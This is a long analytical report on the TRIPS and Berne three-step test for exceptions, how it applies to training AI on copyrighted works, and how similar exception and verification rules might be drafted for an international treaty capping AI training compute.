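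Canada repealed the stockpiling provision within months. The testing exception, often called a "Bolar" exception after a 1984 American lawsuit, has since spread widely. The EU, which had brought the case against Canada, adopted one in 2004. In 2019 it also allowed generic makers to stockpile during the last six months of the extra protection that European law gives some drugs after their patents expire. TRIPS does not require that extra protection.

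The panels measured narrowness differently. The patent panel asked how much of the owner's legal right the exception removed, while the music panel counted how many businesses could benefit. Neither method follows clearly from the words of the test, and a government drafting an exception cannot be sure which one the next panel would choose.

### A quarter of a century with few rulings

The 2000 copyright report is still the only formal decision on Article 13, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room*. No panel has applied the design version of the test. A 2005 panel applied the shorter trademark clause in a dispute over geographical names and upheld the European exception at issue. WTO members have litigated other open-ended phrases in TRIPS, such as "commercial scale", but two reports from 2000 remain the main authorities on exceptions to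 copyright and patents.

This is surprising, because the American doctrine of fair use has always been an obvious target. It lets courts excuse any unlicensed use after weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. It names no particular kind of user or use, which makes it hard to describe as a "certain special case". When other governments raised this in the TRIPS Council in 1996, the United States replied that fair use pursued essentially the same goals as Article 13, and nobody took the matter further. Israel and South Korea later adopted fair use clauses, and no government challenged those either. This is probably in part because nearly every state has exceptions it would rather not defend before a panel. Also, only governments can bring a case, and few would spend years on litigation over some lost royalties.

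Akinsooto points out in *Scraping By* that the Berne Convention does not apply directly in American courts. Judges apply the domestic statute, and no rule requires them to check that a fair use decision passes the three-step test.

European courts have applied the test and reached opposite results on very similar facts. In 2002 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed companies to circulate electronic press clippings to their own staff without the newspapers' permission, as long as they paid a fee and the files could not be searched as text. In 2005 a court in The Hague held that Dutch ministries could not do much the same for their civil servants, because newspapers were beginning to earn money from digital archives. Switzerland's highest court agreed with the German court in 2007, and treated the fee as an important reason why publishers suffered no unreasonable harm. In France, a man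 who wanted to copy a DVD of the film *Mulholland Drive* for his mother won on appeal in 2005, but the country's highest civil court reversed the decision in 2006, holding that private copies threatened the normal exploitation of films because DVD sales were so important to their financing.

Gervais (2021), in *TRIPS Pluralism*, argues that over two decades WTO panels and the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, became more willing to accept measures with a strong public purpose, such as Australia's law requiring plain packaging for tobacco. He thought that by 2020 they were less likely to find fault with measures to protect health or the climate. But the tobacco case was not decided on the three-step test. The Appellate Body is not currently functioning, and Gervais leaves open whether a future one would follow the trend.

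### Must an exception pass every step?

Both panels treated the conditions as cumulative, so an exception that fails one fails the whole test. Critics object that this favours owners, because a tribunal never considers the benefits of an exception that fails early, as happened with Canada's stockpiling exception. The copyright version is harsher still, since none of its conditions mentions users, competitors or the public.

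In 2008 a group of scholars led by Christophe Geiger, Jonathan Griffiths and Reto Hilty published a declaration from Munich on a "balanced interpretation" of the test. They proposed that courts should assess the three conditions together and should not automatically read exceptions narrowly. An open-ended exception could count as a special case if its scope was reasonably foreseeable. Courts should also consider human rights, competition and scientific progress alongside the owner's income. An exception that served such interests need not conflict with normal exploitation if the owner received fair compensation.

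Mihály Ficsor, a former senior WIPO official, replied that the aim was respectable but the method was wrong. The text joins its conditions with "and", and the committee at Stockholm described them as a sequence. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* agrees with him on the condition concerning normal exploitation. It quotes WIPO's guide to the Berne Convention, under which a use that conflicts with normal exploitation "is not permitted at all", and concludes that compensation can help only an exception that already meets this condition.

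The declaration's critics have the stronger argument about the order of the steps, since the photocopying example is hard to explain otherwise. But how broadly each step is read matters more than the order. Hardly any exception will reach the question of reasonableness if "normal exploitation" means every market an owner might one day enter, but most will if it means only the main ways in which owners of that kind of work earn a living. Building on this point, *The Three-Step Test Revisited* (Geiger, Gervais and Martin Senftleben, 2014) argues that the Stockholm delegates meant to preserve national exceptions, and that a country could use the words of the test as the basis for a flexible exception of its own. The Swiss and German clipping cases show that courts can read the test this way without skipping a step, though the Dutch and French cases show that they are not obliged to.

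### Training AI on copyrighted works

The largest current dispute over the test concerns the training of language models, which the delegates in Stockholm could not have foreseen. A developer collects an enormous quantity of text and uses it to adjust the model until it predicts the next word well. This requires copying the text, so the developer needs either the owners' permission or an exception.

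States have chosen very different exceptions. Japan allows anyone to use works for data analysis, including AI training, if the purpose is not to "enjoy" the expression in them, and owners cannot opt out. The law also excludes uses that unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner, wording taken almost directly from the test. Singapore has a similar provision. In the EU, Article 4 of a 2019 directive permits copying for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has reserved the right. The United States leaves the matter to fair use, and its first court decisions, in 2025, were split. The British government favoured an exception with an opt-out but shelved it in March 2026, after a consultation that drew 11,520 mostly unenthusiastic responses.

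The EU's exception has now reached its highest court. In July 2023 a free news site about Lake Balaton, run by the Hungarian publisher Like Company, reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) says that when a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep and public criticism of the plan, none of which the article had mentioned. The publisher sued Google for using its articles in the chatbot's answers and in training. It relied on a special EU right for press publishers and claimed no copyright in the articles. A court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice of the European Union four questions, two of which concern training.

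The Court's Advocate General, Maciej Szpunar, is a legal adviser who proposes how the judges should decide. On 3 November 2026 he advised them not to answer the training questions, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles (CJEU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026, press release). For completeness, he still gave his opinion on them. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he finds that training involves copying, that the data mining exception generally covers it, and that the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation". He warned that some of his views on these hypothetical points were provisional.

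*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the exception's two conditions. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they may not take them from pirate libraries or break through technical barriers. They must also respect an owner's machine-readable opt-out, such as one in the file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.

An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges had started deliberating by early November 2026 but had not delivered a judgment by early December. If they follow Szpunar's advice, they will leave the training questions undecided, and only a later case could settle whether the EU's exception passes the test.

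Commentators who apply the test to AI training disagree at every step. On "certain special cases", Akinsooto argues that the EU exception qualifies because it covers one defined activity, whereas fair use is open to any use and Japan's "non-enjoyment" exception takes in most AI training. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions don’t allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) maintains that no exception covering every kind of AI training could be a special case. It contrasts a tool that helps doctors with diagnosis with a service that produces songs to compete with human ones. The panel's report on American bars supports both sides. The panel required clear limits, which favours the EU exception because the activity it covers is defined. But the panel also counted who could benefit, which weighs against the EU exception because it is open to every developer and reaches almost everything that people can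 lawfully read online.

The argument over normal exploitation is partly about a market that barely existed when Japan and the EU wrote their laws. Publishers now sell licences for AI training. The Associated Press, for example, licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023. If selling such licences is a normal way to earn money from a text, then training on the text without paying competes directly with those sales. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* cites Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors as evidence of what this market is worth. The settlement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the judge had already held that the training itself was fair use.

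The reasoning is also circular, a problem the 2000 panel met in a simpler form. Developers buy licences partly because they fear that the law requires them to. A clear exception would shrink the market and a clear prohibition would enlarge it, so a court cannot tell from the market's size alone which of the two the treaty demands. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, notes that Szpunar accepts both that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Szpunar still finds no conflict with normal exploitation.

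A second objection concerns what the models produce. A model trained on novels can write new ones at almost no cost, and these may crowd out human authors without copying a sentence from any of them. In a 2025 case against Meta, the American judge Vince Chhabria suggested that this "market dilution" could count against fair use. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* would apply the idea under the three-step test if AI output served the same purpose as human work, readers found the two interchangeable, and human sales in that segment fell or foreseeably would. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* also treats output that replaces the original as relevant to the test, and argues that the data mining exception does not fit generative uses. Wolters Kluwer's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* urges caution about the dilution argument.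 Copyright has never entitled a novelist to stop others from writing in the same genre, however many of them there are, and Szpunar notes that it does not protect against competition as such. This seems the stronger position on the text of the test, which protects the exploitation of "the work" and not its author's market share, though it does little for writers whose income is at risk.

The dispute over the last condition centres on the opt-out. Akinsooto argues that it saves the EU's exception, because owners can refuse before anyone uses their work and then sell a licence. But she also notes that many individual authors lack the technical knowledge to make a machine-readable reservation. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* compares the opt-out to the formalities that Berne abolished, because authors lose the right to refuse unless they act. It adds that an opt-out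 comes too late for works already in a training set, and that owners can rarely check whether foreign developers respect it. On checking, Cornelißen reports that Szpunar points to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. A summary may tell an author which large collections a developer used, but it will often not show whether a particular book or article was included.

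The disagreement extends to whole legal systems. Akinsooto concludes that the EU comes closest to passing the test and that the United States and Japan fail it. *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* relies on the same panel report but concludes that the EU's framework fails and that American fair use, because it is flexible, is better placed to pass if judges take lost markets seriously. Much of the disagreement comes from economic facts that nobody has established. Schrepel found 34 passages in the Advocate General's opinion that assert something about the market for content, including prices, bargaining power and substitution. Eighteen of them cite no source. Most of those passages bear on chatbot answers as well as on training, and Schrepel accepts that several are standard assumptions. Still, judging what counts as a "normal" market or an "unreasonable" loss requires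 economic evidence, which takes years to gather for a new technology.

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution asking that EU copyright law apply to every generative AI system on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it. The resolution also called for compulsory payment to copyright owners. It does not bind the European Commission, which alone can propose such a law. If such a law passed, an American company could train a model lawfully at home and still break EU law by selling it in the EU.

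No WTO member has brought a case over AI training. *From TRIPS to Training Data* argues that the 2000 panel built its framework for "photocopiers and cable retransmissions", and that "normal exploitation" needs a new reading or a new negotiation now that a model trained on a work can reduce demand for that work. It recommends that the TRIPS Council open formal talks on the test before a panel has to decide. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) similarly urged the EU's judges in May to be cautious in Like Company. Akinsooto would prefer a new agreement under the Berne Convention that says how the test applies to training and treats training licences as part of a work's normal exploitation. The main obstacle, she writes, is the United States, which is home to the leading AI companies and could decline to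 join.

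## Writing a similar test for exceptions to AI limits

A government that accepts a limit on AI training will want exceptions to it, just as the governments at Stockholm wanted to keep their exceptions for school anthologies and copies for blind readers. Its hospitals may want a large diagnostic model, and its safety institute may need to train a model in order to test it. Drafters could list the permitted exceptions or write a general test for them. The limit itself could likewise be a specific number of FLOP or a general criterion such as "unacceptable risk".

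### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of legal drafting, Louis Kaplow (1992) compared rules and standards by cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because lawmakers have to settle the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to predict what a tribunal will think reasonable, and the tribunal then has to decide that from the evidence. People are also more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply how it applies to them.

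A rule is worth writing when it covers many similar acts, as a speed limit does. Frontier training runs are few and varied. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a guide to a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, cites an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025. With so few cases, a standard such as "unacceptable risk" looks like the better choice, but a developer that misjudges the risk may cause irreversible harm, and a rival government can check a number more easily than another government's opinion.

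Standards also let large companies influence the law. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, modelled a regulator that watches what firms do before it sets the requirement. The regulator learns something about firms' costs from their conduct, but a firm that is large relative to its market will act strategically to influence the requirement, which it cannot do when the rule is fixed in advance. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so if a tribunal looked to industry practice to decide which precautions were "reasonable", those companies' own conduct would strongly influence the decision.

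### How numerical limits go out of date

A number in a law usually stands in for something harder to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, describes what happens when the number stops serving the law's purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers because other countries might have used them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, and in 1991 the limit was 195. As foreign manufacturers caught up, the government raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000, so that it doubled roughly once a year. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines achieved little, but the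 government kept the measure until 2006.

Legal wording can fail in the same way. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned states from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union built a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so it never counted as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on better wording until 1979. In copyright, an American law of 1992 put a royalty on digital recording devices because Congress expected digital tape to take over, but its definitions excluded music stored on computer hard drives. The law therefore did not cover MP3 players, which copied from hard drives.

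The export limit had to rise because computers everywhere got faster, but a safety limit on training compute would have to fall as algorithms improved. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given ability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leave runs below 10²² FLOP unsupervised. If the yearly factor is g, an unsupervised run could match the ability of a run banned at the start after t years, where gᵗ = 100. That would take a little over four years if g = 3, and about thirteen and a half months if g = 60.

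Even counting FLOP requires careful drafting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most of their training with shorter numbers, so a developer could argue that hardly any of its operations count. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The count is also hard to check at present. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act and the revoked American order both relied on the developers' own figures. It adds that developers might stay under a threshold by splitting a run across reporting boundaries, or by training a small model on the answers of a large one.

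The Institute for Law & AI recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, review the rule regularly and update it quickly. It concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on whether purpose clauses work. A single government can update a rule quickly. After the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia sold China modified chips that fell just within the limits. A year later the Commerce Department banned those chips too, and waived the usual 30-day wait. To update a shared rule quickly, states would need a procedure they had all accepted beforehand.

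### The limits and carve-outs in MIRI's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include such a procedure in their full draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They also argue that numerical caps avoid disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. One of their precedents is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

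| Type of training run | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | no oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring; only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | banned |

The largest cluster the draft allows outside monitored facilities has the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The ban is severe, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above some level outright. MIRI's level is the lowest, and the highest are a thousand times higher.

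The draft allows exceptions for medical technology, self-driving cars, safety testing and anything else that the Director-General, who heads the agreement's technical body, considers safe. An exempted run may exceed the ban's limit under supervision, or a smaller one may be presumed approved. The exception for anything considered safe makes the list open-ended, and the draft gives no criteria for "safe" beyond one official's judgement.

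The procedure has two versions. In the 2025 paper, the council that oversees the technical body consists at first of the United States and China, and either can veto an exception. The other version is a draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV of that draft requires a two-thirds vote of a larger council for exceptions, and Article III sets out the council's membership.

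| | 2025 paper | Website version |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China at first | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Exceptions to the limit | technical body decides; either council member can veto | two-thirds vote of the council |
| Changing the threshold | technical body proposes; either council member can veto | majority of members voting, if consensus fails |
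| Emergency change | director-general alone, for 30 days | the same |
| Amending the main text | agreement of the council | no member state may object |

Under the website version, changing the threshold is easier than granting one exception. Ten of the fifteen members must be present for a vote, so six could raise the threshold for everybody. Exempting a single hospital's project would take at least seven votes, or ten if "two thirds" means two thirds of the whole council. A government that could not win an exception would therefore have a reason to press for a higher threshold.

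The paper's version has a different weakness. As algorithms improve, an unchanged threshold becomes more permissive every month, and either power could veto a reduction. Even an emergency reduction lapses after 30 days unless both powers accept it. Scher and colleagues say that requiring agreement makes it harder for short-term pressure to relax the limits, which would be true if a fixed threshold gave fixed protection. To slow the improvement in algorithms, they also want to restrict research that makes training more efficient. If some of that research continued anyway, the veto would favour whichever power wanted looser rules. The veto in the Berne Convention has frozen its text in a similar way, although the delay matters less for copyright.

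### Approval in advance or judgement afterwards

Kaplow's later article, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), distinguishes how precise a law is from when its details are decided. The three-step test is imprecise, and panels decide the details after a state has acted. A licensing body also applies loose criteria, but does so before anyone acts. A treaty could therefore use an open-ended test for exceptions and still give each developer a firm answer before training begins.

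MIRI's draft takes this approach for medium-sized runs. The developer's state reports the code, the data and the planned FLOP, and training starts only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site have both agreed in writing. In the website version, a run is approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, unless the agency says it needs longer. If the agency has too few staff, it would stop harmless projects under the first version and let dangerous ones through under the second.

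The main argument for deciding in advance whether to allow an exception is that some mistakes cannot be undone. When Canada lost its WTO case, it could repeal its stockpiling provision within months, and patent owners had lost only some sales. If a government lost a case over a trained model, copies of the file might already be abroad. But a tribunal that rules afterwards has better evidence, because it can test the finished model, while inspectors at the start have only the code, the data and a forecast. Advance approval also gives each power a veto over the other's medical research, and governments could trade approvals for concessions on unrelated matters. WTO panels at least publish their reasons, which helps other states predict the next decision.

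The two methods can be combined, with inspectors approving individual runs and a tribunal hearing complaints that a state's whole category of exceptions is too broad. The existing drafts are weak on handling such complaints. Miotti's treaty leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. MIRI's gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, far quicker than any trade case, and then the council decides whether there was a violation. In the 2025 paper the council acts only by agreement, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

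### A three-part test for exceptions

The following test is an illustration made for this account and does not come from any published proposal. It adapts the copyright version of the three-step test to a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP:

*A party may permit training above the limit only (1) in a special case that it has defined in advance, (2) where the training does not conflict with the purpose of the limit, and (3) where it does not unreasonably increase the risk to other parties.*

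The second part of the test needs a stated purpose. Article I of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft supplies one by forbidding states to permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Inspectors could check some of the facts relevant to each part, but every part would still require judgement.

| Part | What inspectors could check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
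| Defined special case | who may train, for what stated use, how often and with how much compute; how many laboratories qualify | how many are too many |
| No conflict with the purpose | training data, code and techniques | whether the model is a material step towards superintelligence |
| No unreasonable added risk | where the finished model is stored, who can reach it, results of safety tests | how much risk is reasonable, and for what benefit |

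**A large medical model.** A national health service wants to train a model on X-rays and other scans using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, this would take 1,000 H100 chips about 58 days. An exception for one named developer, one run and a fixed ceiling clearly meets the first part of the test, and inspectors could compare the chips' running time with the ceiling. Whether it meets the second part depends on the training data. A model trained only on scans is unlikely to be able to write software or plan experiments. If the developer added a large share of the public internet so the model could talk to patients, it would be training a general language model with medical knowledge. Inspectors with access to the data could see the difference, although they might disagree over how much general text is too much.

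The third part could still cause trouble for a medical project. If its model were trained on genetic sequences to design vaccines, other states might fear that it would also help somebody design a pathogen. This fear is not far-fetched, since the revoked American order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. An exception for "medical technology", as in MIRI's list, would cover both the scan model and the sequence model. The third part would distinguish between them, but only after an argument about how likely misuse was and how valuable the vaccines were.

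**A safety evaluation run.** Most evaluations test a finished model without changing it, so a training limit does not affect them. But testers sometimes train a model further to find out how dangerous it could become in the wrong hands. Suppose a public institute wants to use 2 × 10²³ FLOP to do this with a model that predates the agreement, twice what MIRI's draft allows. The case is easy to define. The second part of the test is harder to judge, because the run would help states decide where the limit should be but would also produce a more dangerous model. The exception would be much easier to defend if the institute kept the model in a monitored facility and deleted it afterwards. Inspectors could watch the deletion, but it would be harder to prove that nobody had made a copy first.

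A developer could also call its ordinary training an "evaluation" and keep the improved model. The definition should therefore require that an outside body run the test and that the developer not receive the result. A tribunal could check both conditions without deciding what the developer intended.

A state might pass a law that exempts "research and development" from the limit. Nearly every frontier model is a research project until its developer releases it, so most laboratories would qualify. The exemption would fail the first part of the test under either of the two approaches from 2000. Most of the industry could benefit from it, which is what the panel on American bars would have counted, and it would remove almost all of the protection, which was the Canadian patent panel's concern. The evidence would be fairly easy to get, because MIRI's draft requires states to register every large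 chip cluster and update the list every 90 days.

A narrower exemption would be harder to judge. The state might exempt only universities, few of which own enough chips to exceed the limit. A company could then fund a university laboratory and train its next model there. The bar panel's method of counting potential users would catch this arrangement, but it would also count universities with no such plans. The state would therefore do better to cap the total compute that all exempt runs may use in a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

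Drafters could reduce arguments over the third part by presuming that an exempt run is reasonable if it uses no more than ten times the limit, it trains only on listed kinds of data, and the finished model stays inside a monitored facility. Another state could rebut the presumption with evidence of danger. Most medical projects could then go ahead without a debate about risk, and the tribunal could spend its time on the unusual ones. However, the ceiling would again be a number of FLOP, which states would have to keep lowering as algorithms improved.

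## Checking whether a state complies

A cap on training compute does little good if other governments cannot find out who is training what. TRIPS has no inspectors, so governments learn of breaches by reading one another's laws, asking questions in Geneva and, most often, hearing from companies that have found copies of their products on sale. These methods work well for breaches in published laws or goods on open sale, but they work badly for breaches in how police and courts behave, and they would not uncover a secret training run.

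### Laws on file in Geneva

Article 63 of TRIPS requires members to publish their intellectual property laws, along with final court judgments and administrative rulings of general application. Members must also send the laws to the TRIPS Council, where every WTO member has a seat. Any member can ask another in writing for more information, or for a particular judgment that it believes affects its rights. Members may withhold confidential information if releasing it would impede law enforcement or harm a company's legitimate commercial interests.

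The Council also reviews each new member's laws. Other governments send written questions, the member answers them, and delegates follow up at a meeting. The member also completes a standard questionnaire on enforcement, which covers how long infringement cases take and what they cost.

At the Council's meeting of 12–13 November 2026, 11 members notified it of laws or regulations, and two named contact points for enforcement, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026). The Council also finished reviewing Samoa's laws and began reviewing Vanuatu's. Both countries joined the WTO in 2012 as least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies, and so had extra years to comply. Even so, a review that ends 14 years after a country joins would be far too slow for frontier AI.

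Reviewers depend on a state's willingness to answer their questions. When China joined the WTO in 2001, it agreed to a special review of its commitments every year for eight years and a final one in the tenth. It generally answered other members' questions orally and maintained that it had no obligation to answer in writing. In October 2005, the United States, Japan and Switzerland used Article 63 of TRIPS to ask China how it had punished piracy and counterfeiting in individual cases, and received little of what they asked for.

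### Owners who notice

Private owners of intellectual property do most of the investigating. Brand owners hire investigators and make test purchases, and drug companies watch foreign registers for generic copies of their products. They then take their findings to a government that can act. American industry groups file submissions every year for the Special 301 lists. In the EU, companies can ask the European Commission to investigate a foreign trade barrier, which is how the Irish collecting society started the case about music in American bars.

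Relying on rights owners to report breaches costs the treaty's administrators nothing and directs attention to breaches that cause real losses. But owners look only where money is at stake, and their estimates of piracy come from people with an interest in high numbers. A company that sells in the accused country may also hesitate to give evidence against its government.

### How many pirated DVDs make a crime

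In April 2007 the United States brought the case *China – Intellectual Property Rights*. Article 61 of TRIPS requires members to criminalise wilful counterfeiting and piracy "on a commercial scale". China did so only above certain thresholds, such as 500 copies of a DVD or about $7,000 worth of counterfeit goods. The United States argued that this gave dealers a safe harbour, because a shop with 499 pirated discs in stock could not be criminally prosecuted.

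The United States read "commercial scale" broadly, to include people who copied for financial return in the marketplace. The WTO panel noted that American negotiators had proposed a clause on "wilful and commercial" copying in October 1988, but that the final text used the word "scale" instead. It concluded that "commercial scale" refers to quantity, and that piracy meets this standard when it reaches the "magnitude or extent of typical or usual commercial activity" for a given product in a given market. The amount required could therefore be large for one product and small for another.

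This definition decided the case, because the United States had not gathered evidence to fit it. According to *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*, by the trade lawyer James Mendenhall and published by the American Society of International Law, the American evidence consisted of the Chinese measures themselves, industry reports on the quantities police had seized in raids, and press articles. Many of the seizures fell below the thresholds. The panel dismissed the articles as anecdotal. It found that the raid figures lacked context, since they gave the number of discs police had found but not how many an ordinary DVD seller in that market would have.

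The panel accepted that the thresholds excluded some commercial activity from prosecution, but it could not tell whether they excluded anything that Article 61 covers without figures such as the number of discs an ordinary DVD stall in a Chinese city carried. If that number were 300, a threshold of 500 would have let commercial-scale piracy go unpunished, and the United States would have had a strong claim. If it were 2,000, the threshold would have been harmless for DVDs.

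The panel found only that the United States had failed to prove that China's thresholds breached TRIPS, not that the thresholds complied, so each side could present the result as it liked. China called the report a "broad affirmation" of its system, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report on China IP Protection* (2009), and neither side appealed.

The United States won its other two claims at least in part, and both concerned written rules. China denied copyright to works that its censors had banned, and its customs regulations allowed officials to auction counterfeit goods after only removing the brand. China amended both rules in 2010. A complainant can prove what a law provides by producing its text, but proving how the law works in practice takes market data that may exist only in the accused country.

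TRIPS requires that customs officers "shall have the authority" to order the destruction of counterfeit goods. In ruling on the customs claim, the panel also held that a state must give its officers this power but need not make them use it in a particular way. ASIL notes that a government could still argue that another country never uses such a power, although it would struggle to assemble the evidence. A state could comply with an AI treaty that used the same wording even if its regulator had the power to halt dangerous training runs and never used it. Drafters could instead require regulators to act in defined circumstances, and require each state to report how many runs its regulator examined and how many it stopped. These reports would give complainants the kind of figures that the United States lacked in 2009.

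### A policy found in court orders

The EU's case, *China – Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, concerned a court practice that was not written in any Chinese statute. Phones connect to mobile networks through shared technical standards such as 4G, and companies own patents on parts of these standards that every phone maker has to use. Patent owners and phone makers often sue each other over royalties in several countries at once. In August 2020 China's Supreme People's Court ordered the patent owner Conversant not to enforce a judgment against Huawei that a court in Düsseldorf had given the day before. An order that stops a party from suing or enforcing a judgment elsewhere is called an anti-suit injunction. The fine for disobeying this one could reach 1 million renminbi a day, then about $145,000, according to China IP Law Update's *WTO Reverses on Appeal EU’s Loss Regarding China’s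 Anti-Suit Injunctions* (2025). Chinese courts issued several more such orders against foreign patent owners.

The EU suspected that the orders were part of a deliberate policy, and in July 2021 it used Article 63 of TRIPS to ask China for information about them. China replied that TRIPS did not oblige it to respond. When the EU filed its complaint in February 2022, it had to reconstruct the policy from individual court orders, the Supreme People's Court's guidance and official statements supporting it. Chinese courts had not published all the orders, and one missing order, from a dispute between the phone maker Xiaomi and the American patent owner InterDigital, became an issue in the case, as World Trade Scanner (2025) reports.

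The panel accepted the reconstruction and found that China had a policy of restricting patent owners in this way, which began with the Supreme People's Court's guidelines, had political backing and operated through individual judgments (EU Reporter, *EU appeals panel report in WTO dispute with China on anti-suit injunctions*, 2025). It also found that China had breached its transparency duties and had to share information, including court judgments, with other members. But the panel rejected the EU's argument that the policy itself broke TRIPS, because it read the agreement as governing mainly what a member does in its own territory.

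The EU appealed to arbitrators through a substitute for the Appellate Body that it, China and some other members had set up. On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators largely reversed the panel. According to IPPT's *WTO Arbitration* (2026), their two main points were that the policy counted as a general rule even though nobody had enacted it, and that a member must give effect to TRIPS "without frustrating the functioning of the systems of protection" in other members' territories. China's policy breached that duty because it kept patent owners from using their rights in Europe.

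The arbitrators recommended that China bring its measures into conformity with TRIPS, Third World Network reported. China cannot repeal an unwritten policy, so outsiders have to infer compliance from the absence of new orders, even though Chinese courts had left at least one earlier order unpublished. The EU had already opened a second case in January 2025, over Chinese courts setting worldwide royalty rates for standard-essential patents.

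Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* suggests that the award's reasoning could also stop courts in Germany, Britain and the United States from issuing similar orders. The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) objects that the award departs from the settled reading of Article 1.1 and reduces national autonomy. A duty not to frustrate other states' systems would be useful in an AI treaty because it would cover a government that moved its developers' banned training runs to a country outside the agreement, or that used its courts to stop a company from answering foreign inspectors.

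The EU had advantages that no government would have with a secret AI project. The courts had addressed their orders to the patent owners, who knew about them and had good reason to tell the EU. Even so, almost five years passed between the first order and the award.

### What a secret training run leaves behind

Intellectual property owners can report infringement, but a secret training run has no injured owner to report it. An AI agreement would therefore need verification, meaning a way for one state to check that another is keeping a commitment.

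*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a rare joint work by Chinese and Western researchers, starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that another party can check. "We are developing AI safely" is impossible to check, but "no one used the chips in this building for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP between January and March" is at least a factual claim. The paper distinguishes approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections and audits fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic records under proof, and checks on chips and data centres under infrastructure. According to the paper, some mechanisms are more mature than others, and practical arrangements will require further research, testing and talks with authorities and industry.

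In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) are more confident that governments can constrain frontier AI development and deployment in ways outsiders can verify and audit. How verifiable compliance is depends greatly on the commitment. A large training run needs a lot of hardware and electricity, which are visible, while a research idea may need neither.

How visible a run is depends on the threshold. The table below assumes a 100-day run on Nvidia H100 chips, each working at its full speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. It also assumes 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including the server and cooling.

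| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips for 100 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | about 120 | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | about 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | about 12,000 | 16 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | about 120,000 | 160 megawatts |

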